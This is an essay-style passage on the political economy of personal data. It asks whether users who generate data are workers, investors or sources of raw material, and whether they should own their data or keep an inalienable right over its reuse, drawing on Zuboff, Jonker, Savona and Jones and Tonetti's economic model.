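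The differences between data generation and labour do not refute Jonker's argument, which gives a reason to regulate data generation like labour rather than a definition of labour. The argument also allows for mixed cases. Skills, for instance, stay with the worker, as labour does, but firms invest in them through training, as they invest in capital.

### Users as exploited workers

Theorists of digital labour go further and say that users are workers whom platforms exploit. Tiziana Terranova, whose idea of "free labour" shaped this tradition, wrote that "the Internet is animated by cultural and technical labor through and through". Christian Fuchs, a Marxist media scholar, applies Marx's rate of exploitation, which divides the value workers produce for their employer by the value of their wages. Fuchs concludes that the rate has no upper limit for users because they receive no wage.

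By Fuchs's measure, Ana, using her map app, is more exploited than a person who labels images all day for a dollar or two an hour. But most people would judge the labeller's position far worse, because the labeller gives up the day and needs the money.

Venkatesh uses a looser notion of exploitation that avoids this. An exploited person can meet a need only by making a deal that benefits the other side and harms that person in some way. Platform users are harmed by becoming cut off from their own behaviour, which firms turn into predictions that users neither own nor understand. They may still be better off than without the platform, just as a badly paid worker may be better off than an unemployed one.

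But a town's only grocer can exploit customers in this way too, by charging them too much. Venkatesh therefore needs a reason to call users producers instead of overcharged consumers. One reason is that the grocer receives cash, while the platform receives data and has to turn them into something it can sell. This shows that somebody produces something, but it could be the platform's engineers rather than its users. Venkatesh also argues that data usually express the self, as Marx thought work does. This is true of posts and photographs but not of a location trace, and a private diary expresses the self without being work for anyone.

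### Users as a source of raw material

Zuboff (2019), a Harvard professor who popularised the term "surveillance capitalism", rejects the idea that users are sellers. Google at first treated its records of people's searches as waste. It then learned to improve the search engine with them, so any value users created came back to them as better results. In 2001, when investors wanted revenue after the dot-com crash, Google began using the records to match advertisements to users. Its revenue rose from $86 million that year to $3.2 billion in 2004. Zuboff calls the data beyond what a firm needs to improve its service "behavioral surplus". Firms use this surplus to predict what people will do, and their customers are the companies that buy the predictions.

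Zuboff describes users in that market as a natural source of free raw material, "neither buyers nor sellers nor products". Like Jonker, she draws on Polanyi, but for a different purpose. She argues that earlier capitalism turned human life and nature into labour and land that people could buy and sell, and that Google then brought private experience into the market. On this account, calling users workers misses what is new, which is the taking of private experience rather than work.

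Zuboff's account fits observed data best, especially when firms collect them secretly, because people can't sell something without knowing that it has changed hands. It fits less well when Ana types a friend's name or lets the map app use her location. Venkatesh considers this a voluntary sale, even if users don't know exactly what they are selling. Zuboff cites a 2015 survey in which 91% of respondents disagreed that a discount was a fair trade for collecting personal information without their knowledge, and 55% rejected the collection as a fair exchange for better services. These figures show that people dislike the trade, but people often agree to trades they dislike.

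Jonker reports another argument from Zuboff's work, that users do not labour because nobody pays them for their data. The argument is weak, since slaves and people who care for relatives also work without pay.

The disagreement affects what a reformer would ask for. Users who are selling their data could demand a better price or better terms, but if firms are taking something that was never for sale, a wage would legitimise the taking. Zuboff looks to democratic limits on the practice and says society may even outlaw it. Phenomenal World (2020) groups labour-based proposals with property-based ones, since both attribute the injustice of data collection to the lack of a formal right over production.

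### Users as investors

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Are Data Subjects Investors?*, start from an 1871 American case in which the court awarded manure dropped by passing horses to the man who had gathered it. The usual view of data as exhaust similarly favours whoever collects the data. Kim and colleagues argue that users are better understood as investors, although they may also be consumers or workers.

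They define an investor as anyone who is justified in receiving a financial security in exchange for contributing a resource. A security is a bundle of rights, which may include rights to money, information, a say over decisions and resale. Someone can be an investor without knowing it, just as a court can find that someone is an employee whatever that person believes.

A firm's assets equal its liabilities plus its equity, which is what remains for its owners after debts. If data are an asset, a firm that receives them must also record a matching liability or equity. For data that identify a person, Kim and colleagues propose a claim like a bank deposit. The person can ask for the data back, and meanwhile receives a service as a kind of interest. For data that don't identify anyone, such as the fact that somebody in Palo Alto ordered a certain book one evening, they propose a claim like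 a share.

Suppose a firm has software worth 90 and receives non-identifying data worth 10. Training on the data makes the firm's assets worth 30 more, and the firm provides contributors with services worth 10, leaving a gain of 20. Contributors supplied 10 of the original 100, so they get a tenth of that gain, or 2, on top of their original 10. The other shareholders keep the rest.

However, balanced books don't show that contributors should get this share. If a firm receives something valuable and owes nothing for it, the books still balance because the gain goes to the existing shareholders. Kim and colleagues recognise this and say their argument depends on contributors keeping some property interest in the data they hand over. They compare contributors to a customer who pays for a $2 coffee with a $20 bill and is still entitled to the change. As evidence of such an interest, they cite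 the European right to erasure and the Californian right to stop a firm from selling one's information.

But those rights cover only information about identifiable people. European privacy law does not apply to truly anonymous data, the kind for which Kim and colleagues want to give people a share in the firm's growth. The legal evidence therefore supports the deposit much better than the share.

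Kim has since moved closer to the labour view. In *Are We Horses?*, Kim and Vincent argue that scrolling, clicking and solving reCAPTCHA puzzles can be "a thin form of labor" for data-driven firms. They care more about whether platforms use the data on fair terms than about who owns it. They draw on debates about household production, in which people do valuable work without an employer or a wage. The comparison is limited, because cooking and childcare take real effort and can't be put off, and neither is true of scrolling.

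### Data as an asset of the firm

The 2025 edition of the System of National Accounts, the United Nations standard by which governments measure their economies, counts data as a produced asset, like software. The producer is the organisation that observes, records and stores the information. Statisticians generally estimate the value of data that a firm makes for itself from the firm's costs of producing them, including staff pay. They treat whatever the firm observes, such as Ana's journey, as outside production.

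A dataset could be a firm's capital and also partly the product of contributors' labour, just as a machine tool is capital to the factory that uses it and the product of a toolmaker's work. Counting data as capital therefore doesn't refute the case for treating it as labour. The accounts do, however, contradict the idea that contributors already count as producers.

### What the classification would change

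Lawmakers would protect Ana differently depending on whether they saw her as an investor or a worker. Managers know much more about a company than its shareholders do, and may run it in their own interest. Investor law therefore requires companies to publish information, bans insider trading and obliges managers to act loyally. Workers' main difficulty is that they can't get better terms alone, so labour law lets them form unions and strike, and sets minimum conditions that no contract can waive.

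Ana has both problems, since she knows little about what happens to her data and could do little about it if she knew. Kim and colleagues note that privacy law already requires firms to tell people which data they hold and how they use the data, while no such rule lets customers of a sandwich chain find out how it spends their money. They think this makes users look like shareholders. Jonker replies that shareholders' ignorance is built into the relationship, because they leave the running of the company to others. A platform, by contrast, could describe each new use and ask permission first, and users with more power might insist on it.

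Jonker also cites European rules on cookies, the small files that let firms track people between websites. The rules require notices and consent, but they have irritated users, who go on accepting the tracking. Jonker concludes that ignorance isn't the real problem. The evidence for this is less clear than Jonker suggests, since people who dismiss a notice without reading it remain ignorant.

Investors have votes as well as information. Kim and colleagues imagine an annual meeting at which contributors vote on how the firm manages its data, and this would require no payments. Under ordinary company law, though, votes are proportional to holdings, so Ana would have almost no influence. A union could give each member one vote and could also threaten to withhold data.

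### Six hard cases

*The Dimensions of Data Labor* (Li, Vincent and colleagues, 2023) proposes defining data labour as activities that "produce digital records useful for capital generation", whether or not the person knows about it or is paid. This is much wider than the everyday idea of work. Six cases test how well this and competing definitions work.

Solving a reCAPTCHA puzzle can involve the same action as paid image labelling. A visitor clicks on every square with a traffic light, which labels the picture, and a paid labeller may do the identical task for a few cents. The two are then in the same position as Joti and Johan. The puzzle is more like work than anything Ana does with her map app, because it is a set task that the visitor would rather skip. But it takes seconds, and a visitor who refuses usually loses access to only one web page.

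People who label data may need the money to live on. An article from the US Social Science Research Council describes vulnerable workers in Asia, Latin America and Africa who earn less than $2 an hour producing and labelling training data. Even these workers may lack legal protection, since many laws that protect employees exclude independent contractors.

A courier's location trace may be indistinguishable from Ana's if both drive down the same street with the same app. The courier's work is the delivery, and producing the trace takes no more effort than it takes Ana. But the courier's bargaining position is different, because carrying the phone is a condition of earning a wage, and the delivery company may later use the traces to set tighter schedules or train route-planning software. All three of Jonker's parallels hold, because the courier is already a worker, and a union that bargains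 over schedules could bargain over the traces too.

Ana's loan record fails the everyday test. Repaying the loan takes priority over much else in her life, but the bank owes her no wage for it. She is more dependent here than with the map app, since she may need credit or a flat and can't stop the bank from recording her instalments. The investor view runs into trouble because, if borrowers could withdraw their repayment records at will, like deposits, those who had missed payments would withdraw theirs first. The remaining records would then make borrowers look more reliable than they are.

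During a hospital scan, the patient lies still while a technician and a radiologist do the work. Yet Jonker includes research subjects among people whose recognised labour consists partly in having certain traits, so a volunteer who lay in the same machine for a paid study might count as working. The patient's need for the scan is more urgent than most workers' need for a particular job, because refusing it could mean missing a tumour. But the patient needs care, and the data are a by-product of it. If a company later trains diagnostic software on the scan, the patient's say will depend more on medical privacy law than on any bargain.

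A thermostat log grows while the household is asleep, so it can't be anybody's work in the everyday sense. Jonker notes that sensors which save energy in a building may also reveal who is in a room and what they are doing, so whether the log is about people depends partly on how it is used. Zuboff describes a study of Nest, Google's smart-home brand, which found that anyone who bought one thermostat and joined its network of connected products would need to review nearly a thousand contracts. A customer who refuses Nest's terms loses the updates that keep the device safe. People can avoid all this by buying an ordinary thermostat, but those who have already installed the smart one have less choice.

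| Case | Everyday work | Bargaining position like a worker's | Raw material | Investor's claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA puzzle | Slightly | Little need, no say over terms | Poor fit, as the visitor does a set task | Like a share, if the labels are anonymous |
| Paid image labelling | Yes | Yes | No | None, if the wage buys all rights |
| Ana's loan record | No | Need for credit, no say over recording | Partial fit | Like a deposit, but unworkable for lenders |
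| Courier's location trace | The delivery only | Yes | Partial fit | Like a deposit while it identifies the courier |
| Hospital scan | No | Urgent need, but for care | Good fit | Like a deposit, or a share once anonymous |
| Thermostat log | No | Weak before purchase, stronger after | Good fit | Like a deposit, or a share once anonymous |

Under Li and colleagues' definition, all six could be data labour, provided that the records help a firm to make money. The definition's main weakness is that it covers both labelling images and sleeping near a thermostat, so it can't be used to decide who deserves a wage. It also makes an activity's status depend on what happens later. Ana's photo tags might become labour years afterwards, when the network first trains a model on them. Li and colleagues think this is already happening to people who wrote articles online before anyone used them to train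 language models. This is a strange result for a theory of work, but a useful reminder that the firm's later uses can matter more than what the contributor did.

Li and colleagues don't rely on the definition alone. They sort data labour along six dimensions, each of which affects how much power contributors have:

- *Legibility* is whether people know that someone is capturing their activity.
- *End-use awareness* is whether they know what the firm does with the result.
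- *Collaboration requirement* is whether they produce the data together.
- *Openness* is whether outsiders can use the data.
- *Replaceability* is whether other people could supply the same thing.
- *Livelihood overlap* is whether the activity is part of how they earn a living.

They stress that any position on these scales is approximate. Applied to the six cases, the dimensions give roughly this:

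| Case | Knows of capture | Knows the end use | Produced with others | Open to outsiders | Replaceable | Part of a livelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA puzzle | Often not | Rarely | No | No | Easily | No |
| Paid image labelling | Yes | Sometimes | No | Sometimes | Easily | Yes |
| Ana's loan record | Yes | Partly | No | Only to lenders and bureaus | Depends on the use | No |
| Courier's location trace | Yes | Partly | No | No | Easily | Yes |
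| Hospital scan | Yes | Rarely | With medical staff | Sometimes, for research | Hard for a rare disease | No |
| Thermostat log | Vaguely | Rarely | With the household | No | Easily | No |

Li and colleagues treat legibility as a necessary condition for power, because contributors who don't know that a firm is recording them can't object. It isn't sufficient, since some crowdworkers knowingly accept tasks that invade their privacy because they need the income. Collaboration can increase or reduce contributors' power. Reddit users who already knew one another have organised a joint departure from the site, but anyone who leaves such a community alone loses friends. Openness reduces contributors' power, because they can't withdraw a dataset that others have already copied.

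How easily a person's data can be replaced depends on what it is used for as well as whose it is. A credit bureau studying how borrowers in general behave can do without Ana's history because it can use thousands of others, but a bank deciding whether to lend to Ana needs hers. A patient with a rare disease has more leverage over a company building diagnostic software than a patient with a broken wrist does.

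Li and colleagues also discuss how long data stay useful, which they call shelf life. Traffic forecasts need constant new readings, so a map company would soon notice if many drivers stopped supplying them. An image-recognition model can learn from photos that are years old, and its developer would keep the photos it already has if people stopped uploading today.

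## Ownership of data compared with a worker's right over its reuse

Withholding new data gives Ana little say over the records that firms already hold. If she owned her photos, driving history and loan record, a firm would have to ask her before reusing them. But she could also sell them outright, and she would then have no more say over them than if she had never owned them.

### The parts of ownership

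Lawyers describe ownership as a bundle of rights. The legal philosopher A. M. Honoré listed eleven rights and duties in 1961, and thought a person could lack some of them and still be an owner. The owner of a house in a historic district, for instance, may live in it, rent it out and sell it, but not knock it down. The four rights that matter most for data are the rights to exclude other people, use the data, earn money from them, and transfer all these rights to somebody else.

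Suppose Ana owned a year of her driving data. She could refuse to show it to an advertiser, use it to check a mileage claim, and charge a map company for access. She could give the map company a licence, which is permission to use something on stated terms while the owner keeps it. The licence might let the company forecast traffic but forbid it to pass the data to an insurer. If she sold the data outright, the company would decide whether to give it to the insurer, and Ana could no longer refuse anyone access.

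Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank, notes that "trading" is not quite the right word for data, because the seller usually still has them afterwards. If Ana sold her driving data, she could keep a copy and go on checking her mileage, but she would lose her say over what other people do with their copies. Losing that say hardly matters when someone sells a car, since the next owner's trips have nothing to do with the seller. Ana's driving data, however, would still show where she lives and when she is out.

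Ana could try to sell her data on condition that the company never gives them to an insurer. But a contract generally binds only the people who made it. If the company broke its promise, Ana could sue the company, but an insurer that had bought the data in good faith might be able to keep them. A lasting right over reuse has to follow the data from one holder to the next, and Ana must be unable to lose it by accepting terms she hasn't read. Ownership could meet the first requirement but not the second, because an owner can give it up by clicking to accept the terms.

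### What an employer gets for a wage

Calling data labour doesn't solve this problem, because an ordinary worker has no say over the product either. A baker earns a wage and the bakery keeps the bread. If Ana's trace were her work and the map company her employer, the company would owe her only a fair wage and could sell the trace to an insurer.

The same rule applies in the United States to creative work, which is far more personal than bread. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Works Made for Hire* explains that when employees create something as part of their regular duties, the employer counts as the author, and owns the copyright from the start unless the two sides have signed an agreement to the contrary. Some commissioned work, including translations and tests, falls under the same rule if both sides agree to it in writing. Authors who sign away a copyright can, under certain conditions,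 cancel the transfer later, and they can't give up this right in advance. The right doesn't cover works made for hire, so employees don't have it for what they create as part of their regular duties.

In her 2026 paper, Savona discusses the lawsuit that The New York Times brought against OpenAI and Microsoft for copying its articles to train AI. The newspaper holds the claim even for articles that its staff reporters wrote.

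People who label images for AI developers already have most of what "data as labour" would literally provide, because their labelling is recognised as work and they are paid for it. But the customer keeps the labels and can train a second model on them without asking the labellers. An argument for giving workers a say over reuse therefore needs a further premise. Writers have looked for one in Locke's theory of property, authors' licences, the payments performers receive for reruns, and the fact that personal data describe a person.

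### Locke and the fruits of labour

The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke argued that people own themselves and therefore their labour. In his view, someone who mixes their labour with a thing nobody owns makes it their property, provided that they leave enough, and as good, for others. Carrigan (2016), in *A Lockean case for the ownership of personal data*, reports a simple application from Craig Lambert's book *Shadow Work*. Customers do unpaid jobs for firms, such as scanning their own groceries, and Lambert thinks that any information this work produces belongs to them. *Data dispossession* traces the wider habit of thinking of data as property to Locke's influence on the public imagination.

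Locke's argument doesn't clearly support workers, though. In his own examples, the turf his servant has cut becomes Locke's property, just like the grass his horse has eaten. He apparently saw no conflict between owning one's labour and selling it along with whatever it produces. Although Ana never agreed to be anyone's servant, she did accept the map company's terms of use, which may well give the company the trace.

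The philosopher Francis Cheneval makes a more detailed Lockean case for owning personal data. He argues that people own the data they generate when they register their details or make transactions that leave traces. A firm that processes the data can become a co-owner, but the person the data describe is always an owner too. Mainz (2020), in *But anyone can mix their labor*, replies that Cheneval relies on two incompatible grounds.

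If processing data creates ownership, anyone who processes data about someone else can come to own it. Mainz imagines a famous actor, Smith, who tells his friend Jones over dinner that he has terminal cancer. Jones secretly transcribes the conversation and sells it to a tabloid. On this theory, Jones owns at least part of the data because he recorded it. In another version, Jones is a doctor who notices the symptoms and writes them down before Smith says anything. Smith has done no work, so Jones owns the record alone.

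Cheneval could answer that Smith owns the data because they are part of him and he owns himself. But then Smith owned them before anyone did any work, and labour adds nothing, just as a doctor doesn't acquire a share of a patient's body by treating it. Mainz finds the self-ownership argument more promising but thinks it needs much more defence. This is awkward for the data-as-labour proposal, because the version of the argument that protects Smith doesn't depend on his work.

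Ana's trace raises the same difficulty. The map company wrote the software, pays for the servers and cleans the readings, so if labour decides ownership, its claim is at least as good as hers. Her few speed readings are also a very small part of the traffic forecast. Robert Nozick raised a similar problem when he asked whether someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea comes to own the sea or has merely wasted the juice. Liberty Matters (2021) reports a related criticism, that Locke seems to treat labour as a substance that people can mix into things. Bas van der Vossen tries to defend the theory by starting from the idea that our work is personal. This supports a translator's claim better than Ana's, because her commute is personal mainly in what it reveals about her.

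Property in information could also affect people other than its owner. Mainz thinks Locke's condition about leaving enough for others is easy to meet, since any number of people can hold the same data. Błaszczyk, in *Lockean Intellectual Property Refuted*, objects that property in ideal objects could stop others from doing things they need to do to survive. Both can be right, because there is enough information for everyone until somebody can forbid copying.

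### An author's licence

In 2019 Savona asked why a firm pays to license someone else's patent but doesn't pay for the data it takes from its customers and staff. Both come from outside the firm, which has to process them before they are worth much. She compared three ways of sharing the value.

If data are capital, the government taxes the firms that profit from them. Ana benefits through the public budget, if at all, and has no say over reuse. Savona notes that governments dislike taxing capital for fear of discouraging investment, and that a supranational authority is better suited to taxing data than a national one. If data are labour, the firm pays a wage, or adds a premium to the wages of employees whose data it uses. Savona worries that people might then produce masses of useless data to earn more.

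She suggests treating data as intellectual property, which the person who generates them licenses to the firm for a fee. Workers who lose their jobs would keep their claim, and former customers would receive fees for as long as the firm uses their data. People could also charge for marketing uses while sharing their data for health research at no charge. This comes closest to a right over reuse, because the fee depends on how the firm uses the data, not on hours worked.

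The comparison with authors is the weak point. Savona bases people's claim on their investment in their own personal knowledge. That describes an experienced employee well, but Ana needs no special knowledge to drive to work. Copyright protects original expression, and a location trace has none. In 1991 the US Supreme Court rejected the idea that effort alone is enough for copyright, and let a publisher copy the names and numbers in a rural telephone company's directory. An author's licence therefore suits Ana's photo much better than her loan record.

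Authors can also sign away their rights, at least in some countries. Savona mentions that Italian, French and Spanish speakers say "authors' rights", a term with no word for property. German law goes further and doesn't let living authors transfer the copyright itself, only grant rights to use the work. An employed writer remains the author. German employers must also pay extra for staff inventions that they take over. These rules show that paying a wage doesn't have to give an employer every right to what a worker creates. But German authors can grant exclusive rights broad enough to leave them with little practical control, and employers usually get such rights.

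Savona thinks all three approaches depend on tracing data, which she calls the most crucial obstacle to putting them into practice. A tax office must know which profits come from data, and someone who charges a licence fee must know who is using the data. She proposes starting with the consent records that firms already keep under European privacy law and building up to a "General Data Tracking Regulation".

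A consent record shows that Ana agreed to something, but not how much her data added to a product. Paying her a fee requires an estimate of that contribution, while letting her refuse reuse requires only a log of who received the data and for what purpose. A say over reuse is therefore easier to administer than a share of the proceeds. But a system that could track the data on all of Ana's journeys as it passed from firm to firm would itself be a detailed record of her life that would need protecting.

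### Payments to performers

American film and television actors receive residuals, which are payments for showing their work again or in another medium. The studio owns the film, and the actors have already earned a fee for making it, but they still have a claim on later uses. Data contributors would need a similar right.

Workers' residuals depend on what they have the power to negotiate, not simply on the fact that they work. Actors' and writers' unions went on strike in 1960 over films that studios were selling to television. The actors gave up their claim to residuals on older films in return for money for health and pension funds, and won residuals on newer ones. Film crews' contracts also provide residuals, but these go mostly into shared benefit funds instead of to individuals.

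Residuals also pay actors without letting them stop a rerun. But if a studio wants to put old footage into a different film, the actors' contract requires it to negotiate separately with the performer first. The same distinction could apply to data. Using Ana's trace for another traffic forecast would be like showing a rerun, but she could expect the map company to ask before using it to help an insurer set prices, which would be more like moving a scene into another film.

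However, a film has a short cast that viewers can see, whereas a traffic forecast has millions of contributors and no visible trace of any of them. Ana also has no union contract. Even without bargaining, labour law could give contributors a say over reuse that no contract removes, just as workers can't agree to give up the minimum wage, but somebody would still have to give legislators a reason to include it.

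### A right that nobody can sell

The most direct reason to ban selling the right is that the data are still about Ana after she sells them. A lender or an employer may act on them years later, for purposes that neither she nor the buyer imagined at the time. A seller who can't foresee these uses can't sensibly set a price for them. The philosopher Luciano Floridi goes further, holding that personal information is part of what makes someone the person they are. Mainz finds that view controversial, but the ban doesn't depend on it, because the risk of later harm to the seller is reason enough.

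European law takes a similar approach. Article 8 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone the right to protection of their personal data. Custers and Malgieri (2022), in *Priceless data*, conclude that this right must be inalienable, meaning that nobody can take it away and its holder can't give it up. The Charter doesn't say this explicitly, but lawyers generally regard inalienability as essential to fundamental rights, and many connect data protection with human dignity and the freedom to develop one's own personality. Others think data protection is really a consumer right, even though the Charter calls it a fundamental one.

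Custers and Malgieri extend the point to the GDPR, whose rights to see, correct, erase and move data they also regard as inalienable. They distinguish these rights from the data themselves. Ana can give the map company a copy of her trace, but she can't give away her power to ask for its erasure later. Custers and Malgieri therefore think it misleading to say that people "pay" with their data. It would be like buying a car, taking back the money a month later and keeping the car.

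People may withdraw their consent, but a firm can also process data on other grounds, such as a contract or its own legitimate interests. Custers and Malgieri think that neither of these gives a firm a secure basis for trading in personal data. The GDPR doesn't require anyone to pay Ana, and its protection doesn't depend on her having done any work. It protects the friends in her photo as much as her, even if they didn't know they were being photographed.

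Savona (2026) distinguishes legal ownership, which an authority assigns, from de facto ownership, which exists before and outside the law. She also separates an owner's passive right to keep others out from the active right to use and control what they own. Data protection law gives people something like the passive right, but scholars dispute whether it gives them the active one or lets them sell their data. Savona suggests that recognising people as de facto owners might be compatible with an inalienable right to data protection. They could then claim some credit for the value their data create and contribute the data to a shared pool.

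A firm has de facto control of data because it holds the servers and passwords, but Ana would have it only if other people agreed that she deserves it. The firm could ignore her claim unless a court would enforce it, and if a court would, her ownership would no longer be merely de facto.

### The case for letting people own their data

If Ana can't sell her right to withdraw her data, she also gets a lower price for the data. Suppose they are worth 10 a year to a firm for five years. The firm would pay up to 50 to keep them for good. If it expects a fifth of the remaining contributors to withdraw at the end of each year, it would pay only up to about 34. Ana gets this lower price even if she doesn't intend to withdraw, because she can't commit to staying.

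Ownership would let her take the 50. A firm would also need her permission before using her data, so she wouldn't have to chase it afterwards. Most people understand what it means to own something. The law professor Lawrence Lessig argued in 2002 that if people saw personal data as property, companies that took it would look like thieves. Cheneval imagines people keeping their data in a kind of bank, selling it on a market and using the income to help fund their pensions.

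The case for ownership is stronger than its critics sometimes allow, because without a legal owner, control goes to the firm that holds the data, as it mostly does now. Owners can also delegate the management of their property, while Custers and Malgieri read the GDPR as not letting people delegate most of their rights. On that reading, a cooperative could more easily manage data its members owned than request erasure on their behalf, though the courts have not settled the question.

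The main objection is that people would sign ownership away, as Ana in effect already has with her photo. Whoever takes a photo normally owns the copyright, so she has owned the party picture from the start. Because she owned it, the social network had to put a licence in its terms, which she accepted like other users. Solove, in *Privacy as Property?*, has argued for more than twenty years that owning personal data won't protect people's privacy. A law could allow licences but limit their breadth and forbid outright sales. Ana would then hold an inalienable right, even if the law called it ownership.

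Ownership also works poorly for data that several people produce together. The photo shows Ana's two friends, and the loan record describes the bank as well as Ana. Savona gives genetic data and cameras in public places as other examples. If Ana sold the results of a DNA test, she would also sell information about her sister without her sister's agreement. Open Future's *The argument against property rights in data* (2021) cites the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen, who argues that data exchanges affect whole populations, so nobody can represent all the interests involved by looking after their own.

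Co-ownership needs a rule for disagreements, and the obvious rules all have drawbacks. The US statute in *Terms & Formalities and Ownership of Copyrights* makes joint authors co-owners of their work. American courts generally let each co-owner license the work without asking the others, as long as they share the proceeds. Under that rule, one friend could license a picture that Ana hates. If every owner had to agree, any one of them could block the others, and with enough owners hardly anyone would get to use the data. A right to refuse particular uses raises some of the same conflicts, but it doesn't let one person sell data about another.

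Facts are the hardest thing to own. If Ana owned the fact that she repaid her loan, the bank would need her permission to consult its own record of the payment. *Who Owns Your Data?* (2021) describes data as a mixture of facts and inferences, and lists as one difficulty that they don't look like property. Cheneval accepts that it would be strange for a restaurant guest to own another guest's memories of the evening, so he limits ownership to how people obtain, register and reuse data. Mainz doubts that this helps, because Jones already obtains Smith's location by noticing that Smith is in the restaurant. It is simpler to leave facts unowned and restrict how people may use them, for example by forbidding insurers to set prices with them.

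Europe has some experience with property in data. Since 1996 EU law has given database makers an exclusive right, partly to encourage investment and the spread of data. Open Future reports that the European Commission's 2005 evaluation found "no proven impact on the production of databases", and that a 2017 consultation came to much the same result. In 2017 the Commission also suggested a similar right over non-personal data for the owners or long-term users of connected machines. Open Future recommended giving them access to the data without the power to exclude others. The record of the database right casts doubt on the idea that exclusive rights help data spread, though it doesn't show how individual ownership would work, because the right mostly belongs to firms.

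### One loan record under four regimes

Three organisations would like to see Ana's record of paying on time. A rival lender wants to offer her a cheaper loan. A car insurer thinks people who pay their debts also have fewer accidents. An AI developer wants her record and thousands like it to train software that judges borrowers. The comparison leaves out existing privacy law and credit bureaus so that each regime can be considered on its own.

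If the bank owns the record, it has a reason to refuse the rival, because reliable borrowers are the customers it least wants to lose. It has no such reason to refuse the insurer or the developer and can sell copies to both, while Ana gets nothing and may never learn of the sales.

If Ana owns the record, she can show it to the rival, refuse the insurer and charge the developer a little. But the bank can demand the record as a condition of lending. Since Ana needs the loan, she will probably agree, perhaps for a slightly lower interest rate. The bank is then in the same position as if it had owned the record all along.

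Under a plain wage, the bank might keep control of the record and pay her 2 euros a month, or 24 euros a year, for generating it. If the rival would lend her 10,000 euros at one percentage point less, she would save about 100 euros in the first year, but she can't get that loan without the record. In this case a say over reuse is worth more to her than the wage.

With a retained right, Ana can have the record sent to the rival whatever the loan contract says. She can also tell the bank not to give it to the insurer, but this protects her less than it seems to, because drivers with good records will show them to get a discount and the insurer may assume that anyone who refuses has something to hide. California and Massachusetts avoid this by stopping car insurers from using credit history to set prices. The right also needs exceptions, since the bank has to keep its accounts and borrowers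 can't be free to hide missed payments.

| | Rival lender | Car insurer | AI developer | Payment to Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Firm ownership** | Bank decides, and will probably refuse | Bank can sell a copy | Bank can sell a copy | None |
| **User ownership** | Ana decides, until she signs the record away | Ana decides, until she signs the record away | Ana decides, until she signs the record away | Whatever price she can get |
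| **Plain wage** | Bank decides, and will probably refuse | Bank can sell a copy | Bank can sell a copy | A wage, whatever the later uses |
| **Retained right** | Ana can always have the record sent | Ana can always refuse, but refusing may count against her | Ana can refuse before training, but can't change a finished model | None, unless she or a union negotiates it |

A right that depends on the data being about Ana is hardest to apply to the AI developer. If the bank removes everything that could identify her before it hands over the records, they are no longer legally about her, and she loses that basis for a say in their reuse. She still helped to produce them, however little effort it took. A right based on labour could therefore cover anonymous training data, which a personal right can't, but it would have to cover a contribution that nobody can trace to her any longer.

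## Who should control reuse when data can be copied freely

The rival lender, the insurer and the AI developer could all use Ana's repayment record at once without depleting it. Copying it costs almost nothing, so whoever controls it decides how many people benefit. In one influential economic model, contributors would use this control better than firms do, because they have less reason to keep data from a firm's competitors. Other models are less encouraging, because when Ana shares her data she also reveals something about other people, whose interests neither she nor the buyer has to take into account.

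### How sharing raises output

In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm with *L* workers and *D* units of data produces *L* × *D*^*η*, where *η* measures how important data are. Every sale produces more data. Their main example sets *η* at 0.06, based on a guess that data account for no more than about 5% of national income, so doubling a firm's data raises its output per worker by about 4%. To check the general shape of this relationship, Jones and Tonetti cite image recognition experiments that used between 10 million and 300 million pictures. Doubling the number of pictures cut the error rate by roughly 6%, with no sign of the gains levelling off.

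A firm can learn from other firms' customers as well as its own. Suppose eleven map companies are the same size and find each other's data as useful as their own. If they share all their data, each has eleven times as much without losing any of its own. By the model's formula, output per person rises by about 17%, including the effect of the extra data from increased sales.

### Why firms hoard and contributors don't

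A map company that sells its data earns money from the sale but also helps rivals that might replace it. Jones and Tonetti assume that the yearly risk of replacement grows with the square of the share of data sold, and reaches 20% if the firm sells everything. Shareholders lose their investment when a firm is replaced, but society loses very little, because another firm takes over the product. Firms therefore sell too little data. They also use all their own data, because their customers bear the loss of privacy.

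Ana has no stake in the map company's survival. As Tonetti puts it in slides on the model, a car buyer cares about the car's quality and price, not the name of the company that sells it. Ana weighs what a buyer offers against her privacy, and sells to competitors as readily as to the original firm. Jones and Tonetti deliberately made the loss of privacy severe in the example, where having every firm use all of one's data is as bad as losing 10% of one's consumption.

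They then compared three arrangements with the best possible one. Welfare in the table combines consumption and privacy. A figure of 92.5% means people are as well off as they would be if they lived under the best arrangement but consumed 7.5% less.

| Who controls the data | Share used by the firm that collected them | Share used by other firms | Yearly risk of replacement | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
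| Best possible | 56% | 56% | 6.4% | 100% |
| Consumers | 49% | 49% | 4.8% | 99.5% |
| Firms | 100% | 13% | 0.3% | 92.5% |
| Firms, with a ban on selling | 100% | 0% | 0% | 39.6% |

These figures come from the 2019 working paper. The American Economic Association (2020), summarising the published version, reports that firms sell their competitors about a quarter as much data as consumers would choose to sell. Consumers also sell a little less than would be best, because firms with market power pay too little for data. When Jones and Tonetti varied the assumptions they were least sure of, firm control sometimes came out ahead, though never by more than 0.7%, mainly when firms faced little threat from rivals and people cared a great deal about privacy.

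Recent sales of AI training data show that firms will share data with some buyers, as the model predicts, but not how much they withhold from close rivals. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) documented deals from 2020 to 2025 and found that most licences were non-exclusive, which leaves the owner free to sell the same collection again. Reddit, for example, licenses its users' posts to Google for about $60 million a year. But few of the sellers build AI models, so they risk less than a map company that supplies another map company. Deals that firms refused to make also leave no public record.

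Hoarding can also affect firms that swap data rather than sell it. In earlier models of such swaps, stable arrangements existed when each firm cared only about the accuracy of its own predictions. *The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets* (2026) adds the possibility that one firm's gain in accuracy harms another.

### What payment does in the model

When consumers control the data, firms raise their prices by about 5%, because they know that customers can earn money by selling the data each purchase creates. This income offsets the higher prices, so Ana gains almost entirely from the better products that better-informed firms make.

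Payment still matters because it gives people a reason to let firms sell their data. Jones and Tonetti warn that an opt-out right, which lets people stop such sales but not earn anything from them, could have much the same result as a ban. Anyone who allowed a sale would lose some privacy and get nothing in return.

This is a problem for the retained right described in the loan example. Ana and other borrowers would have little reason to let the AI developer use their records if it offered them nothing, whereas the rival lender rewards Ana with a cheaper loan. A right that only lets people refuse reuse could protect privacy but leave a lot of data unused, so a labour-based version should also let contributors ask for something in return.

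### What consumer control depends on

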